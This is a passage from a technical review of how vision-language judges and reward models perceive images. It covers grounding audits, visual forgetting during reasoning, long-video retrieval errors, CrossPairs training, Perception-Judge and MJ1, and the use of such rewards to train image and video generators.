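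Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments doesn't reliably correct such errors. When Li and colleagues used five runs instead of one, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and 2.6 points for Molmo-72B. Voting favors the verdict a judge reaches most often, so if a judge is right 40% of the time on each independent run, the majority of five runs is right only about 32% of the time.

Accuracy also improved less on reasoning pairs than on counting pairs as models grew. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting pairs fell from 74.1% at 7 billion parameters to 55.9% at 72 billion, while errors on reasoning pairs fell by an average of 6.0 points. Here too, there was more room for improvement on the counting pairs because of how Li and colleagues selected them.

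The studies so far concern answers about images. *Seeing Isn't Believing* also covers generated images. It tested four judges on more than 4,000 outputs containing 40 kinds of deliberate flaws. The judges often failed to penalise the flaws, in some cases more than half the time, and had particular trouble with fine details of composition and position. A critic of generated images may therefore be more likely to miss a misplaced object than an ugly one.

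### Two ways to test whether a judge uses the image

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the verdict changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) audited nine judges this way and found that a low score does not always mean the judge is ignoring the image.

Take the photograph of five mugs again, with one text that correctly counts five and another that wrongly counts six. The audit uses two probes:

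- **Grounded-error detection (GEDR)** leaves the photograph alone. It is the share of cases in which the judge scores the correct text above the false one.
- **The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS)** edits the photograph. The auditor adds a sixth mug, so that the false text becomes true, and checks whether the judge's verdict on that text changes.

Some judges change their verdicts after any alteration to an image, however trivial. To allow for this, VGS subtracts the rate at which the verdict changes when the auditor only re-encodes the image, leaving its content the same:

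VGS = P(verdict changes after the edit) − P(verdict changes after re-encoding).

A judge that ignores the image scores 0 on VGS because it gives the same verdict every time, but a judge that looks carefully can also score 0 if it misses what changed in the image. Suppose it counts five mugs in the original photograph and correctly rejects "six". If a small, dark mug is then added to the photograph, the judge may still count five and reject "six" again, this time wrongly.

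Khanbayov and Kurban turn this into a formula. Let p₁ be the rate at which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly in the original image, p₂ the rate in the edited image, and n the rate of changes after re-encoding. If the verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading matches the text, and a misreading never happens to land on the false value, then

GEDR = p₁ and VGS = p₂ − n, so p₁ − p₂ = GEDR − VGS − n.

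For instance, a judge that reads 90% of original images and 50% of edited images correctly, and changes 4% of its verdicts after re-encoding, has a GEDR of 0.90 and a VGS of 0.46. Subtracting 0.04 from the difference between the two scores gives the 40-point drop in reading accuracy. VGS alone would greatly understate how well this judge reads unedited images, which are the ones it will normally judge.

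The audit used 242 examples from four datasets, two of them very small (16 and 22 examples). The table gives the mean of the four datasets for each judge:

| Judge | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
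| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. On the two larger datasets, the median judge registered only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 but GEDR was above 0.5, the most a judge without the image should reach by chance. An auditor relying on VGS alone would have wrongly concluded that these judges ignored the image.

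The clearest case is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on ScienceQA. It scored the correct text above the false one in all 22 examples, for a GEDR of 1.00, but its VGS was 0.00. Missed edits may not fully explain this. GEDR counts any difference between the two scores, while VGS counts a change only if the score crosses the threshold between accepting and rejecting a text. Khanbayov and Kurban found that this threshold hid some score changes on ScienceQA. In either case, the judge must have used the image to tell the texts apart.

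That result doesn't hold across datasets for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, whose average GEDR over the other three was only about 0.31. A GEDR below 0.5 also doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. The probe counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gives both texts the same score will have a low GEDR even if it detects some of the differences.

A GEDR only slightly above 0.5 is also weak evidence that a judge used the image. When Khanbayov and Kurban ran five judges without images, one result reached 0.64, though the samples were too small to distinguish any of these results from 0.5. With images, every judge scored above 0.64 on ScienceQA.

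The audit doesn't show whether the judges missed an edit or detected it and kept the same verdict. If small edits were just hard to detect, larger ones should have changed more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by making an altered chart bar differ more and more from the original, and found no steady increase in changed verdicts. In some of the apparent misses, the judge could therefore have detected the edit but given more weight to its expectations or to the text it was judging.

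They also compared a blank image with an unrelated one. The four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was unrelated. The four open general-purpose judges changed 24% and 41%. The commercial judges reacted more to having no picture than to having an unrelated one. Tests that remove the image, such as the one by Zou and colleagues, may partly measure this reaction instead of how well a judge uses what an image shows.

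Neither probe predicted which judges would make bad choices. When picking the best of several candidates on chart questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong one only 11% of the time, the lowest rate reported, despite poor results on both probes. VisualPRM-8B did well on both but chose a visually wrong candidate 42% of the time. With so few judges, a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed. But showing that a judge can use an image doesn't establish how often its verdicts will be right.

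### Does attention to the image fade as the reasoning grows?

A critic might also use the image less as its critique gets longer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, found signs of this in three VLMs trained to reason before answering. These models answered questions about images rather than judging answers, so the findings may not apply to critics.

Tian and colleagues interrupted the models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak, which nearly cancelled the benefit of reasoning.

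They then had GPT-5 classify the errors that one of the models, Vision-R1, made after reasoning in full. About 55% were perceptual errors and 33% were logical errors. Many of the perceptual errors were recoverable, meaning that the model gave the right answer at some earlier stopping point. The paper says these were 32.35% of the perceptual errors but elsewhere calls them a majority, which would fit if 32.35% were a share of all errors.

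Both readings probably overstate the harm of long reasoning, because a model gets several chances to be right by luck. Ten independent random guesses on a four-option question would include the correct answer 94% of the time. Tian and colleagues themselves call the measure loose.

Tian and colleagues think the cause is visual forgetting, meaning that the model attends less and less to the image as it reasons. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and the share that went to image tokens fell sharply as Vision-R1 reasoned. To test the explanation, they reinserted the image at four points in the reasoning. Attention to the image jumped each time, and final accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped.

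An image's share of attention falls as the model writes more text, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that the model has lost information about the image. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 91% of it. After the model had written another 1,000 tokens, the image would get 48%. The experiment with the repeated image is better evidence of a loss, because repeating the image changed the answers, though modestly.

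In critics, the effect could make late statements about an image less reliable than early ones. A critic might correctly note five mugs in its second sentence, then argue from a wrong count 500 words later. But results for critics don't suggest that long reasoning generally harms perception. For example, UnifiedReward-Think and R1-Reward both improved on hallucination pairs. In video critics, the frames also take up far more tokens than the reasoning, so the reasoning would hardly dilute attention to the frames.

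### When the evidence never reaches the judge

With very long videos, a judge often gets the facts wrong because it never received the relevant frames. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested judges on collections of about 100 hours of video each. Each question needs evidence from two distant parts of a collection. The false answers contain visual errors that a transcript wouldn't reveal, such as the wrong colour or gesture.

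No judge could take in 100 hours at once, so a retrieval model picked the 64 half-minute chunks that best matched the question, and the judge received two frames from each, along with the sound or a transcript. The best judge, Gemini-3.7-Flash, chose the better answer in 75.4% of the 630 pairs. People agreed with the intended answer in 93.0% of a sample of 152 pairs.

Islam and Song then examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had got wrong and looked for the cause of each error:

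| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | about 61% | The retrieval model didn't select the chunk with the evidence |
| Frame sampling | about 15% | It selected the right chunk, but neither frame showed the decisive moment |
| Reasoning | about 16% | The judge had the evidence but was misled by other material |
| Perception | about 6% | The judge had a legible frame and misread it |

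They attribute the remaining 2% to faulty labels. In about three-quarters of the cases, then, the judge never had the decisive frame. Two evenly spaced frames from a half-minute chunk are 15 seconds apart, so a brief gesture can easily fall between them. Letting the judge request frames, as VR-Thinker does, might help with such gaps.

These judges may misperceive what is in front of them more often than the 6% suggests. Perception accounts for more than a quarter of the 22 errors in which the judge had the evidence. Islam and Song also count it as a reasoning error when a judge fails to pick out the right visual cue among misleading ones, which others might call a failure of perception. The 6% also depends on which errors were chosen. The four judges relied on the same retrieval model, so a missed chunk could mislead all of them at once, while a misread word might affect only one.

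Better retrieval would solve less of the problem than the 61% suggests. When Islam and Song narrowed the search to the two segments that contained the evidence, Qwen-3.7-Flash's error rate fell only from 32.5% to 26.4%, and two other judges improved by 3 to 4 points. These three were not the best-performing judges and may have been less able to use the evidence. The two segments also contained about an hour of video, so the retrieval model still had to find the right chunks, and the frames had to show the right moments.

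Islam and Song also tested whether more visual detail or more reasoning would improve the accuracy of Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. More visual detail per frame changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Raising the reasoning budget from minimal to low increased accuracy from 51.7% to 59.2%, but a high budget added only another half a point.

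## Can training make a reward model see more accurately?

Training a reward model on human preferences can make it worse at reading images. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3, a scalar model for generated images, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM that its developers trained on more than a million preference pairs to produce it. HPSv3 predicts preferences on ImageRewardDB 10.2 points more accurately than the original VLM, but it scores an average of 12.9 points lower on eight tests of composition, position and counting.

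### One image, two prompts

Ordinary preference pairs can't show how well a reward model reads an image, because the model may pick the winner on looks. Su and colleagues therefore use the test mentioned earlier, in which one image x comes with a correct description c⁺ and a wrong one c⁻. The model passes if

r(x, c⁺) > r(x, c⁻).

For a photograph of four red mugs, the descriptions might be "four red mugs" and "five red mugs". Good lighting can't favour either one, and guessing gets 50%. Su and colleagues converted existing benchmarks to this form. The original VLM has no scoring head, so they asked it "Is this a good image of", followed by the description, and used the probability of "Yes" as its score. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

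| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 56.6 | 66.8 |
| Average of the eight visual tests | 89.4 | 76.5 |
| Same things, differently arranged (Winoground) | 83.4 | 66.9 |
| Attributes swapped between objects (SugarCrepe) | 95.7 | 72.1 |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| Counting up to ten (CountBench) | 85.9 | 87.2 |

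The worst loss is in detecting swapped attributes, such as telling "a red mug and a blue jug" from "a blue mug and a red jug". A reward model needs this skill to check whether an image follows its prompt. Older reward models such as ImageReward and PickScore, which don't use a modern VLM, were close to chance on several of the tests.

### Why gentler training was not enough

To study the loss, Su and colleagues trained a smaller VLM, Qwen3-2B, on ImageRewardDB. They updated only the last nine layers of its language model and a new scoring head, leaving the image encoder unchanged. The average score on the visual tests still fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Since the encoder's output was the same as before, the problem must lie in how the later layers or the head used it.

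They call this catastrophic forgetting, but the head may be partly responsible for the result. The original VLM answers through its "Yes" probability, while the trained one answers through a head that has learned only from preferences. That head could ignore visual knowledge that the VLM still has, which would affect anyone using the score in the same way as forgetting. Earlier checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones, which fits a new head still learning which information to use better than it fits steady forgetting.

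They tried three standard ways to preserve what a model has already learned. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts each weight update to a product of two thin matrices, which limits how much training can change the model. LoRA and training only the last four layers each kept slightly more visual accuracy but lost some preference accuracy. None of the three methods came near the original VLM's visual accuracy.

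Weight merging averages the original and trained weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original + λ × trained.

Preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, with no merging. Visual accuracy fell below a straight line between the two models' scores, especially when λ was small. The scoring head always came from the trained model, so at small λ its inputs were internal representations quite unlike those it was trained on.

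The third method drops the head and trains the "Yes" probability itself on preferences. Visual accuracy stayed close to the original, but preference accuracy was about two points lower than with a scoring head. Part of that shortfall may come from the formula, which puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(P(Yes | preferred image) − P(Yes | other image)).

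The difference between the two "Yes" probabilities can't exceed 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. Even if the model gives the preferred image a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, it predicts the human choice with a probability of only 73%, so its loss can't fall below 0.31. Using the log-odds of "Yes" instead would remove this ceiling, but Su and colleagues don't report trying that.

### Making looks cancel out

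Su and colleagues trace the problem to the data. Two images generated for one prompt usually differ in sharpness, style and artifacts as well as in whether they match the prompt. If the better-looking image usually wins, a model can predict most labels without checking whether either image matches the prompt.

They make this precise by splitting the reward into two parts. The image-only part, a(x), is the average score that image x gets over all prompts, and the remainder, m(x, c), is how much better or worse it does with prompt c:

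r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c).

For an ordinary pair, with preferred image x₁, rejected image x₂ and a shared prompt c, the difference in scores is

r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c) = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)].

Training can increase this difference by changing either bracketed term. Suppose the preferred image scores 2 points higher on looks, and the model can't tell which image has the right number of mugs. The loss is already down to −ln σ(2), or 0.13, so learning to count would lower it only slightly.

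Su and colleagues' remedy is to add training pairs, called CrossPairs, that share an image and differ in the prompt. The image-only part is now the same on both sides and cancels:

r(x, c⁺) − r(x, c⁻) = m(x, c⁺) − m(x, c⁻).

A model that scores an image only on its looks gives it the same score with either prompt, so its loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, however attractive the image is. It can lower the loss only by scoring the image differently for the two prompts.

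CrossPairs need no new human labels. Su and colleagues built 37,444 of them from existing datasets by changing correct descriptions with simple rules, such as swapping attributes, reversing "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. They mixed these with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB and trained on all the pairs with the same loss and scoring head.

The cancellation removes one shortcut but allows another, because part of the score can also depend only on the prompt. For instance, if most of the photographs show one or two objects, a model can do better than chance by preferring the prompt with the smaller number. A model can learn this shortcut from CrossPairs but not from ordinary pairs, which share a prompt.

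### What CrossPairs recovered

The results below are accuracies in percent for Qwen3-2B and for two reward models trained from it with the same settings:

| Test | Original VLM | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Average of the eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
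| Spatial relations (CV-Bench) | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

CrossPairs raised the visual average by 6.9 points without lowering preference accuracy. This brought the average almost back to its original level, partly because counting became better than it was originally. On the six tests that don't involve counting, the average is about 90% for the original VLM, 81% after training on preference pairs alone and 87% with CrossPairs. CrossPairs made the model worse at spatial relations on CV-Bench, although two of the five source datasets cover them.

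Like the added training data, the visual tests use one image and a constructed wrong description, so a shortcut that relies only on the prompt could help on both. MJ-Bench is a better check because each of its alignment pairs has two generated images for the same prompt, with human labels for which image matches better, so a preference for certain prompts doesn't help. Accuracy on MJ-Bench rose from 62.4% to 68.0% overall and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting. The model must therefore have become better at matching images to prompts, and image generators trained with it improved too.

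Much of the benefit comes from the extra visual data, whatever its form. Su and colleagues also trained a version on the same sources formatted as ordinary questions and answers, using the usual token-by-token loss alongside the preference loss. It averaged 82.2% on the visual tests, achieving more than half of the improvement seen with CrossPairs, and its preference accuracy was 65.2%. CrossPairs may have done better because the question-and-answer training doesn't act directly on the scoring head.

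A second VLM, SmolVLM2-2.2B, showed the same pattern. Its visual average fell from 76.1% to 69.4% with preference pairs alone, but only to 73.6% with CrossPairs.

All of these are scalar models that write no critique. Su and colleagues expect the method to work for generative and pairwise reward models but haven't tested it on them. It is also unclear whether models that critique generated images show the same loss. UnifiedReward averaged 77.2% on the visual tests, but there is no figure for the VLM it started from, so we can't tell whether training lowered the score.

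Models that critique written answers should be less prone to this problem, because the two answers in each pair already share an image, as in a CrossPair. This may help explain why critic training improved LLaVA-Critic-R1's answers to visual questions. The misleading cues in these pairs are in the text, where the better answer is often also better argued.

### Perception-Judge's altered answers

Park and colleagues tried to remove that cue by training on answers whose visual facts are wrong but whose reasoning is intact. They started from MMPR, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers to questions about images, and built each training example in four steps:

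1. A strong VLM such as GPT-5 checks the preferred answer against the known correct answer, and the team discards the example if they disagree.
2. The VLM lists three to six visual details that matter for the question but aren't stated in it, such as a count or a colour.
3. It rewrites the answer with some of these details changed, keeping the structure and the logic.
4. It writes another version with changed details and faulty reasoning.

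The result is a triplet of a correct answer, one with false visual facts, and one with both false visual facts and bad reasoning. The method relies on VLMs being better at inventing subtle visual errors than at detecting them. The dataset has about 3,000 examples. Nearly half are general questions about images, and the rest mainly cover science, mathematics, documents and charts.

The judge writes its reasoning and then scores all three answers. Its reward depends on how close their order is to the correct one:

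| Judge's order, best answer first | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, false facts, false facts and bad reasoning | 1 |
| The same, with two neighbouring answers swapped | 2/3 |
| The correct answer last or the worst answer first, with the other two in order | 1/3 |
| Completely reversed | 0 |

An output in the wrong format gets no reward. Park and colleagues describe the reward as based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. But with three answers, plain edit distance is 2 for every wrong order, so it couldn't produce the different rewards in the table. Those rewards equal 1 minus a third of the number of pairs in the wrong order.

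A judge can score well on this scale without looking at the image. If it always recognises the bad reasoning and ranks that answer last, then guesses the order of the other two, its reward is equally likely to be 1 or 2/3, averaging 0.83. But GRPO compares rewards within a group, so the difference between 1 and 2/3 still provides a training signal. Park and colleagues sample five outputs per triplet. If three have the right order and two swap the first two answers, their advantages are +0.82 and −1.22, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. Once a judge can spot bad reasoning, nearly all of its training signal comes from distinguishing the correct answer from the one with false facts.

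### How much did the judge improve?

Training Flex-Judge-VL-7B this way cut its error rate on pairs where only visual details were altered from 23.5% to 14.3%. Response anchoring, where the judge answers the visual question correctly when asked directly but still fails to prefer the correct answer, fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of pairs. Errors where the judge also answered the question incorrectly fell from 9.4% to 6.7%.

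The second drop doesn't prove that the judge sees better. The figure would also fall if the judge misread as many images as before but rejected more of the altered answers for some other reason. The judge's accuracy on the direct questions before and after training would be more informative, but Park and colleagues don't report it.

They also measured agreement with human judgments on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where people rated answers that models had written in the ordinary way:

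| Judge | Scoring (correlation) | Pairs, without ties | Distance from human rankings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 0.303 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| Perception-Judge, trained from it | 0.350 | 64.5% | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.356 | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| Perception-Judge, trained from it | 0.381 | 69.1% | 0.444 |

The correlations here are plain means over the benchmark's 14 sources. The published average for GPT-4o, 0.439, matches its results for the individual sources, but the published averages for these four judges, from 0.404 to 0.466, are higher than their results give. The claim that Perception-Judge equals leading commercial models at scoring depends on these higher averages, since both versions are clearly behind GPT-4o on plain means.

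The gains are real but small, and most of them don't seem to depend on the altered answers. In an ablation with 10,000 training examples per version, Park and colleagues compared their data with ordinary MMPR pairs, using their published averages:

| Training of Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Scoring (correlation) | Pairs, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary MMPR pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% |
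| Altered answers, judged in pairs | 0.458 | 64.4% |
| Altered answers, judged as triplets | 0.476 | 64.8% |

Training on ordinary pairs accounts for 0.050 of the 0.072 gain in correlation and 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained on pairs. With the same pairwise reward, switching to altered answers added only 0.004 to the correlation and 0.3 points on pairs. Perception could still have improved a lot, because people's ratings on this benchmark also depend on helpfulness, detail and reasoning. To show that the altered answers caused the error rate to drop to 14.3%, the team would have to report that rate for the version trained on ordinary pairs too.

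### Perception or the generator's style?

Perception-Judge improved most on errors made in much the same way as those it was trained on. Park and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, so the judge hadn't memorised the images. But the correct answers came from MMPR, while one VLM wrote both false versions in every training triplet, so the judge may have learned to recognise how that VLM writes. Even with instructions to keep the format, the VLM may favour certain words, or change a number in one sentence and leave a trace of the old one in another.

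Learning to recognise even some of the rewritten answers would greatly lower a judge's error rate without improving its vision. Suppose a judge reads the disputed detail correctly in 70% of pairs and chooses wrongly in the other 30%. If it then learns to recognise the rewritten answer in half of the pairs it misreads, its error rate falls to 15%.

Some of the published critiques suggest that the trained judge looks more carefully. In one example, the question is which of two flasks has the higher concentration of green particles. The answer being judged says there are nine in flask A and seven in flask B. An untrained judge repeats those numbers, calls them correct and gives full marks. Perception-Judge counts flask B row by row, gets ten, and gives a low score, in line with the 1 out of 5 that people gave. But Park and colleagues chose this example themselves, and they report that the judge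 still fails on very fine details and complex spatial arrangements.

Researchers could test this better by removing the images and checking whether the judge still picks out the altered answers, or by having the same VLM paraphrase the correct answers so that all three share its style. Testing the judge on errors written by another model or by people would show how far the skill transfers.

Khanbayov and Kurban's image edits would be the most direct test, since a judge that reacts to the writing will keep rejecting an altered answer even after an edit makes it true. They recommend always adding their check on the unedited image, but their proof that this check measures vision assumes that nobody could tell the two texts apart without the image. Training on one generator's errors could make that assumption false, and a high score on the check would then mean little without the image edits.

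### Writing observations down first

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) presents a judge from the company Haize Labs that describes each image first, based on the idea that a model attends to the images most at the beginning of its output. The judge then lists the claims in each candidate, checks them against its descriptions, applies the criteria for the task, and gives two scores.

The prompt alone helps a little. On 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2, it raised the accuracy of the untrained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 62.4% to 66.2% on image edits. On reasoning with images, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, a difference of only eight or nine pairs.

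Kumar and colleagues then trained the model on written examples, and afterwards with GRPO, using a reward for the format, the right verdict and consistency. To check consistency, they swapped the two candidates, along with everything the judge had written about each, and had the judge redo only the evaluation and the scores. The consistency reward was 1 if the judge still preferred the same candidate and 0 if it now preferred the other one because of its position. Before they added this reward, the model chose the first candidate about twice as often as the second. The trained judge scored 77.0% on the full benchmark, higher than Gemini 3 Pro in the developers' own comparison.

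The consistency reward is a good remedy for position bias, but it is a weak test of whether a judge sees images accurately. A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes without looking at any image. A judge that miscounts also passes if it gives the same candidate the same wrong count after the order is swapped. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle produce such "consistency theater". Their judge is never rewarded for making accurate observations, whereas ImageDoctor earns reward for boxing the flaws that people marked.

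They do show that the untrained model uses the images when it follows their prompt. When they replaced the real images with ones from other examples or with a blank square, its accuracy fell to near chance and its verdicts became less consistent. But reinforcement learning could strengthen shortcuts that the untrained model didn't rely on, so the trained judge needs the same test. Khanbayov and Kurban list both MJ1 and Perception-Judge's training data among the things they have not yet audited.

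## Do critiques lead to better images, videos and answers?

A reward model can improve what a generator produces in three ways. Suppose someone again asks for four red mugs on a shelf. The developer can have the generator make several images and keep the one with the highest score. The developer can also train the generator to make images like the high-scoring ones more often. Finally, a critique that mentions a missing mug can help make the prompt clearer for a second attempt. Only this third use draws on the content of the critique. The first two need only scores or choices, which a reward model can provide without writing anything.

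### Picking the best of n outputs

Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes n images from different random starting points, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If 30% of a generator's images have the right number of mugs, the chance that at least one of eight is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. But the user gets a correct image only if the reward model gives one the highest score.

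Su and colleagues used their CrossPairs reward model, which writes no critique, to pick the best of 50 images for each prompt in the GenEval benchmark. GenEval's prompts specify objects, colours, positions and counts, and an object detector checks the images. The generator SD-Turbo scored 64.5% with CrossPairs and 62.4% with the next-best reward model. FLUX.1-Schnell scored 78.1% with CrossPairs and 75.7% with the next-best. The paper reports an average gain of 4.0%, which its introduction describes as a lead over other reward models, but the lead over the runner-up was smaller, at 2.1 and 2.4 points.

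GenEval scores images with an object detector, which has little in common with a model of human preferences, so the gain is unlikely to come from biases that the detector and the reward model share. But GenEval doesn't measure how attractive the images are.

Selection also works for written answers. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, the model answers each question 128 times and then acts as its own critic to choose one answer. The paper reports an average improvement of 13.8% on five benchmarks. Choosing the most common answer often helps too, so majority voting is a fairer baseline than a single answer.

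Choosing the best of many images is harder for a critic that only compares pairs. Fifty images form 1,225 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 2,450 verdicts, whereas a pointwise model needs 50 scores. A knockout tournament needs only 49 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best image.

### Turning a verdict into a usable score

Training makes the problem worse, because it needs a score for every image the generator makes. Whole-number scores are often too coarse for this. If a critic gives a 4 to all 16 images for a prompt, the generator can't learn anything from those scores.

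Long critiques are also slow. A training run of 300 updates with 256 images each would require 76,800 judgments. At RationalRewards' 0.4 seconds per image, these would take about 8.5 hours. At VR-Thinker's 7.6 seconds per pair of videos, the same number would take almost a week on one GPU.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, avoid all three problems by reading the score from a single token. Their reward model, developed at ByteDance, receives the prompt, two images and a list of criteria, and answers whether image 2 is better than image 1. The reward is

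r = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions).

A VLM already computes the probability of "yes" when it chooses its next token. It gives each possible token a raw value z, and the probability of "yes" is e^(z_yes) divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. With Image 1 as a fixed reference, a pairwise judge can use this probability to score new images one at a time. If "yes" has a probability of 0.62 for one new image and 0.81 for another, both get the same verdict, but the second gets a higher reward.

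The reward is also differentiable, unlike a written score such as "4". A small change in the image produces a small, computable change in the reward. RewardDance trains generators with a method called ReFL, which passes this gradient from the reward model back into the generator.

The choice of reference affects how well the trained generator's images fit the prompt. In one setting, the generator first makes 16 images and the reward model picks two of them as references. Using the best two gave the trained generator a score of 83.6 for fit to the prompt, while using the worst two gave 80.6. A poor reference is probably too easy to beat, so the reward model gives "yes" a high probability for nearly every image and the scores differ less between images.

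Wu and colleagues trained their reward model on reasons from a stronger VLM, with either the verdict or the reasons first. They used the verdict-first format to train generators, so the score came from the first token and no critique could influence it. Adding reasons to the reward model's training still raised the generator's score from 81.6 to 83.6. As with UnifiedReward-Think, the benefit could come as much from the stronger model's judgment as from learning to reason.

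### Training the generator

To train image generators with RationalRewards, which scores each aspect of an image from 1 to 4, Wang and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called DiffusionNFT:

1. The generator makes 16 images for a prompt.
2. RationalRewards critiques and scores each one, and the reward r is the plain average of the aspects that apply.
3. Each reward becomes a weight, w = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((r − mean) / Z, −1, 1), where the mean is over the images for that prompt and Z is a scaling factor.
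4. The update moves the generator towards images with weights near 1 and away from those with weights near 0.

Averaging the scores discards most of the critique. Suppose one image gets 2.5 for fit to the prompt because a mug is missing, and 3.7 for visual quality. Another has all four mugs, but they are badly warped, so it gets 3.7 for fit and 2.5 for quality. Both have a reward of 3.1, and the generator gets no information about which fault to correct. The update receives one number per image, as it would from a scalar model, although Wang and colleagues describe their rewards as feedback on what to improve and why. Any advantage over a scalar model must come from the number being more accurate or more stable.

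They compared RationalRewards with MultiReward, a scalar reward, and with Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose VLM that also writes critiques. The test was UniGenBench++, which covers ten categories such as style, layout and text in images. The published overall scores of the untrained generators equal the average of the ten categories, but several scores after training are higher than that average. The table gives the averages, with the published score in brackets where the two differ by more than half a point:

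| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.6 (66.5) | 67.9 (70.3) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 | 59.6 (62.6) | 62.7 (66.7) | 65.8 (70.6) |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 (80.2) | 81.1 (82.6) |

RationalRewards ranks first either way, though its gains shrink from 4–10 points to 3–7. However, Stable Diffusion's score in the category for text in images fell from 15.2 to 10.1.

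A VLM grades the images on this benchmark, so the judge resembles the reward model. If both fail to detect that a mug is missing, both give the generator credit for an image that a person would reject. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the critiques, because the reward models differ in their training data and base VLMs.

RewardDance has better judges. For images, people checked whether the key elements of 240 prompts were present. For videos, they compared the trained generator with the version before reinforcement learning, and the result is

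net preference = (better − worse) / (better + same + worse).

These are the results with reward models of different sizes. Seedream-3.0 and Seedance-1.0 are ByteDance's own image and video generators:

| Generator | No reward model | 1B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, trained (fit to the prompt) | 67.0 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream-3.0, trained (fit to the prompt) | 74.1 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
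| Seedream-3.0, search only (fit to the prompt) | 74.1 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Seedance-1.0, trained (net preference, text to video) | – | +28% | +45% | +49% |

In the third row, the generator stays unchanged and the reward model repeatedly discards the less promising of several partly finished images.

The size of the reward model mattered more than the form of its output. In an 8-billion-parameter reward model, replacing a regression head with the "yes" probability added 0.8 points for FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 for Seedream-3.0, and adding a reference image added another 1.4 and 0.6. Increasing the reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 2.9 points for FLUX.1-dev and 9.9 for Seedream-3.0. Accuracy on unfamiliar image pairs also rose with model size, from 69.1% to 80.9%.

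A reward model with better perception can improve a generator without writing a critique. Su and colleagues used their CrossPairs model to train the image generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA with DiffusionNFT. They report an average gain of 5.5% on GenEval, which they again describe in the introduction as a lead over other reward models. The training prompts came from ordinary users, so the generators weren't trained on prompts like GenEval's. Only the generator trained with the CrossPairs model produced four signs for the prompt "a photo of four stop signs", though some were distorted.

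ImageDoctor's heatmaps can give a generator more specific feedback than an average score, because training can penalise a warped mug without penalising the rest of the picture. Guo and colleagues claim a 10% improvement in generation quality over scalar reward models. If independent judges confirmed this, it would be stronger evidence for locating flaws than for writing about them. Wang and colleagues likewise report better videos after training a generator with their model, DeScore. Its regression head reduces each critique to a single number, which is used to train the generator.

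### Training models that answer questions

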